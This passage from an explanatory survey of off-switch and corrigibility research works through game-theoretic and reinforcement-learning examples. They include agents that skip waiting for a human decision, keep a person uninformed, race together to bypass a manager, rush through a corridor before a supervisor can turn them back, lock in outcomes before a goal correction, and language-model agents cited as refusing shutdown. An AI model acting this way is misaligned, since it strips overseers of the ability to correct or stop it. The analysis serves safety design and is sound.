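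The designer could instead use Armstrong's utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutting down with exactly the utility it would have expected from continuing. In a simple version, the agent allows the shutdown if the detour would slightly lower its expected utility, but takes the detour if it would slightly raise it. Carey thinks a small gain is quite possible, because the agent might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

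Carey also finds a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which an agent keeps obeying if its model poorly predicts the first orders it receives. Suppose the agent's software confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. The person then appears to order the same action every time, so the agent predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check and stops deferring to her. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will never shut down.

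Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The agent would also need a slight reason to keep the module and no reason to remove it. The detour example shows why verifying the module isn't enough. Carey expects such a system is possible but does not construct one. The calculations cover only a reversed sign, though Carey says a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar failures.

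### When the agent has private information

An agent with the right goal and a rational supervisor may still have a reason not to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a case in which each side has information that the other lacks. In its example, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

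| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can use only what she knows about her own computer. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all cases is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she knows the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. But one time in four, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0 and loses 1. She would have prevented this if she had known what it was about to run.

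Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always safely wait for the person to decide if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it can safely decide without ever waiting if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. Suppose instead that she has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask about both kinds of code, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, it does best to run one kind without asking and ask only about the other, and the average rises to 1.33. When the assistant asks, she then knows which kind of code it has, and she can give different answers for 1.0 and 1.1.

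One remedy is to let the assistant tell her which code it has. In the original example, it can then always wait for her decision, and the average rises to 2. This remedy is less reliable when the assistant can send only a limited set of messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the best assistant from one that always waits to one that almost never does.

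Most of these results hold whether or not the person works out what the assistant's questions imply. More information can even make the outcome worse for her, which gives the assistant a reason to keep her uninformed, as in Emmons and colleagues' work on hidden observations. All of this assumes that feedback is free and that there is only one decision.

### When agents hurry one another

Two agents that would each wait alone may race when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, their joint value is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The uncertainty and the manager's reliability match the earlier case, so each agent alone would slightly prefer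 to wait.

If both agents wait, the first has an expected value of 0.39. It can raise this to 0.41 by launching its campaign at once, because the manager can then no longer choose to run only the other campaign. The second agent now expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. This lowers the first agent's expected value to −0.10, but it would fall further, to −0.18, if that agent went back to waiting. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

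This does not happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that would wait alone also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues show that this result can fail if running both adds even a fixed bonus. Their agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, so they cannot agree to wait.

### Why online learners gain from speed

In the examples so far, the agent weighs a delay against what it would learn from the person's answer. An online learner may never make that comparison. If it earned more reward in earlier attempts when it acted quickly, it learns to act quickly.

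Suppose the online-learning delivery robot always earns 10 for passing through the short corridor, 4 for using the long one, and 3 if the supervisor turns it back. The short corridor takes ten steps, and at each step she has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the robot and turning it back. The robot gets through 11 per cent of the time, so a learner that takes overrides into account, such as ordinary Sarsa, values the short corridor at 3.75 and learns to use the long one. At double speed, the trip takes five steps and the robot gets through 33 per cent of the time. The short corridor is then worth 5.29, so the robot learns to rush through it before the supervisor can turn it back. If she always needed six steps to react, the robot would get through every time at double speed.

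A Q-learning robot ignores the overrides, but discounting can still make it hurry. With γ = 0.97, a reward of 10 is worth 7.37 at ten steps away and 8.59 at five. The robot would therefore drive faster even with no supervisor, so speeding does not count as racing under the test based on the reason for an act. Speeding still halves the time the supervisor has to respond.

Discounting also penalises questions. If the robot has to wait ten steps for an answer, every later reward loses 26 per cent of its value. A firm deadline can make asking worthless. Suppose a training episode ends after 20 steps, an undelivered parcel earns nothing, and the short corridor takes ten steps. A reply that takes 15 steps then guarantees failure, so the robot will learn not to ask, whatever the answers would have been.

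A Bayesian learner may also skip a question because of a deadline, but only to the extent that it believes people care about the deadline. For an online learner, the training set-up determines the penalty for waiting, so a time limit that an engineer added to save computing time has the same effect as one that matters to the customer. The designer can reduce this effect by stopping the clock while the robot waits, so that those steps count towards neither the discount nor the time limit. This removes the penalty for waiting, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to ask, and needless questions waste the supervisor's time.

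An agent may have another reason to act early if a correction will replace its goal. In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a TI-considering agent that expects a correction at noon would gain by fixing rocks in place in the goal area before then, so that it could not remove them after the correction. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to act early.

Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could complete their goals, in one case despite explicit instructions to the contrary. These studies concern how an agent responds to a shutdown, not whether it waits for an answer that has not yet arrived. An experiment on waiting would need to vary how long the answer takes, how confident the agent is and how often the person answers wrongly, because in the off-switch models an agent's willingness to wait depends on all three.
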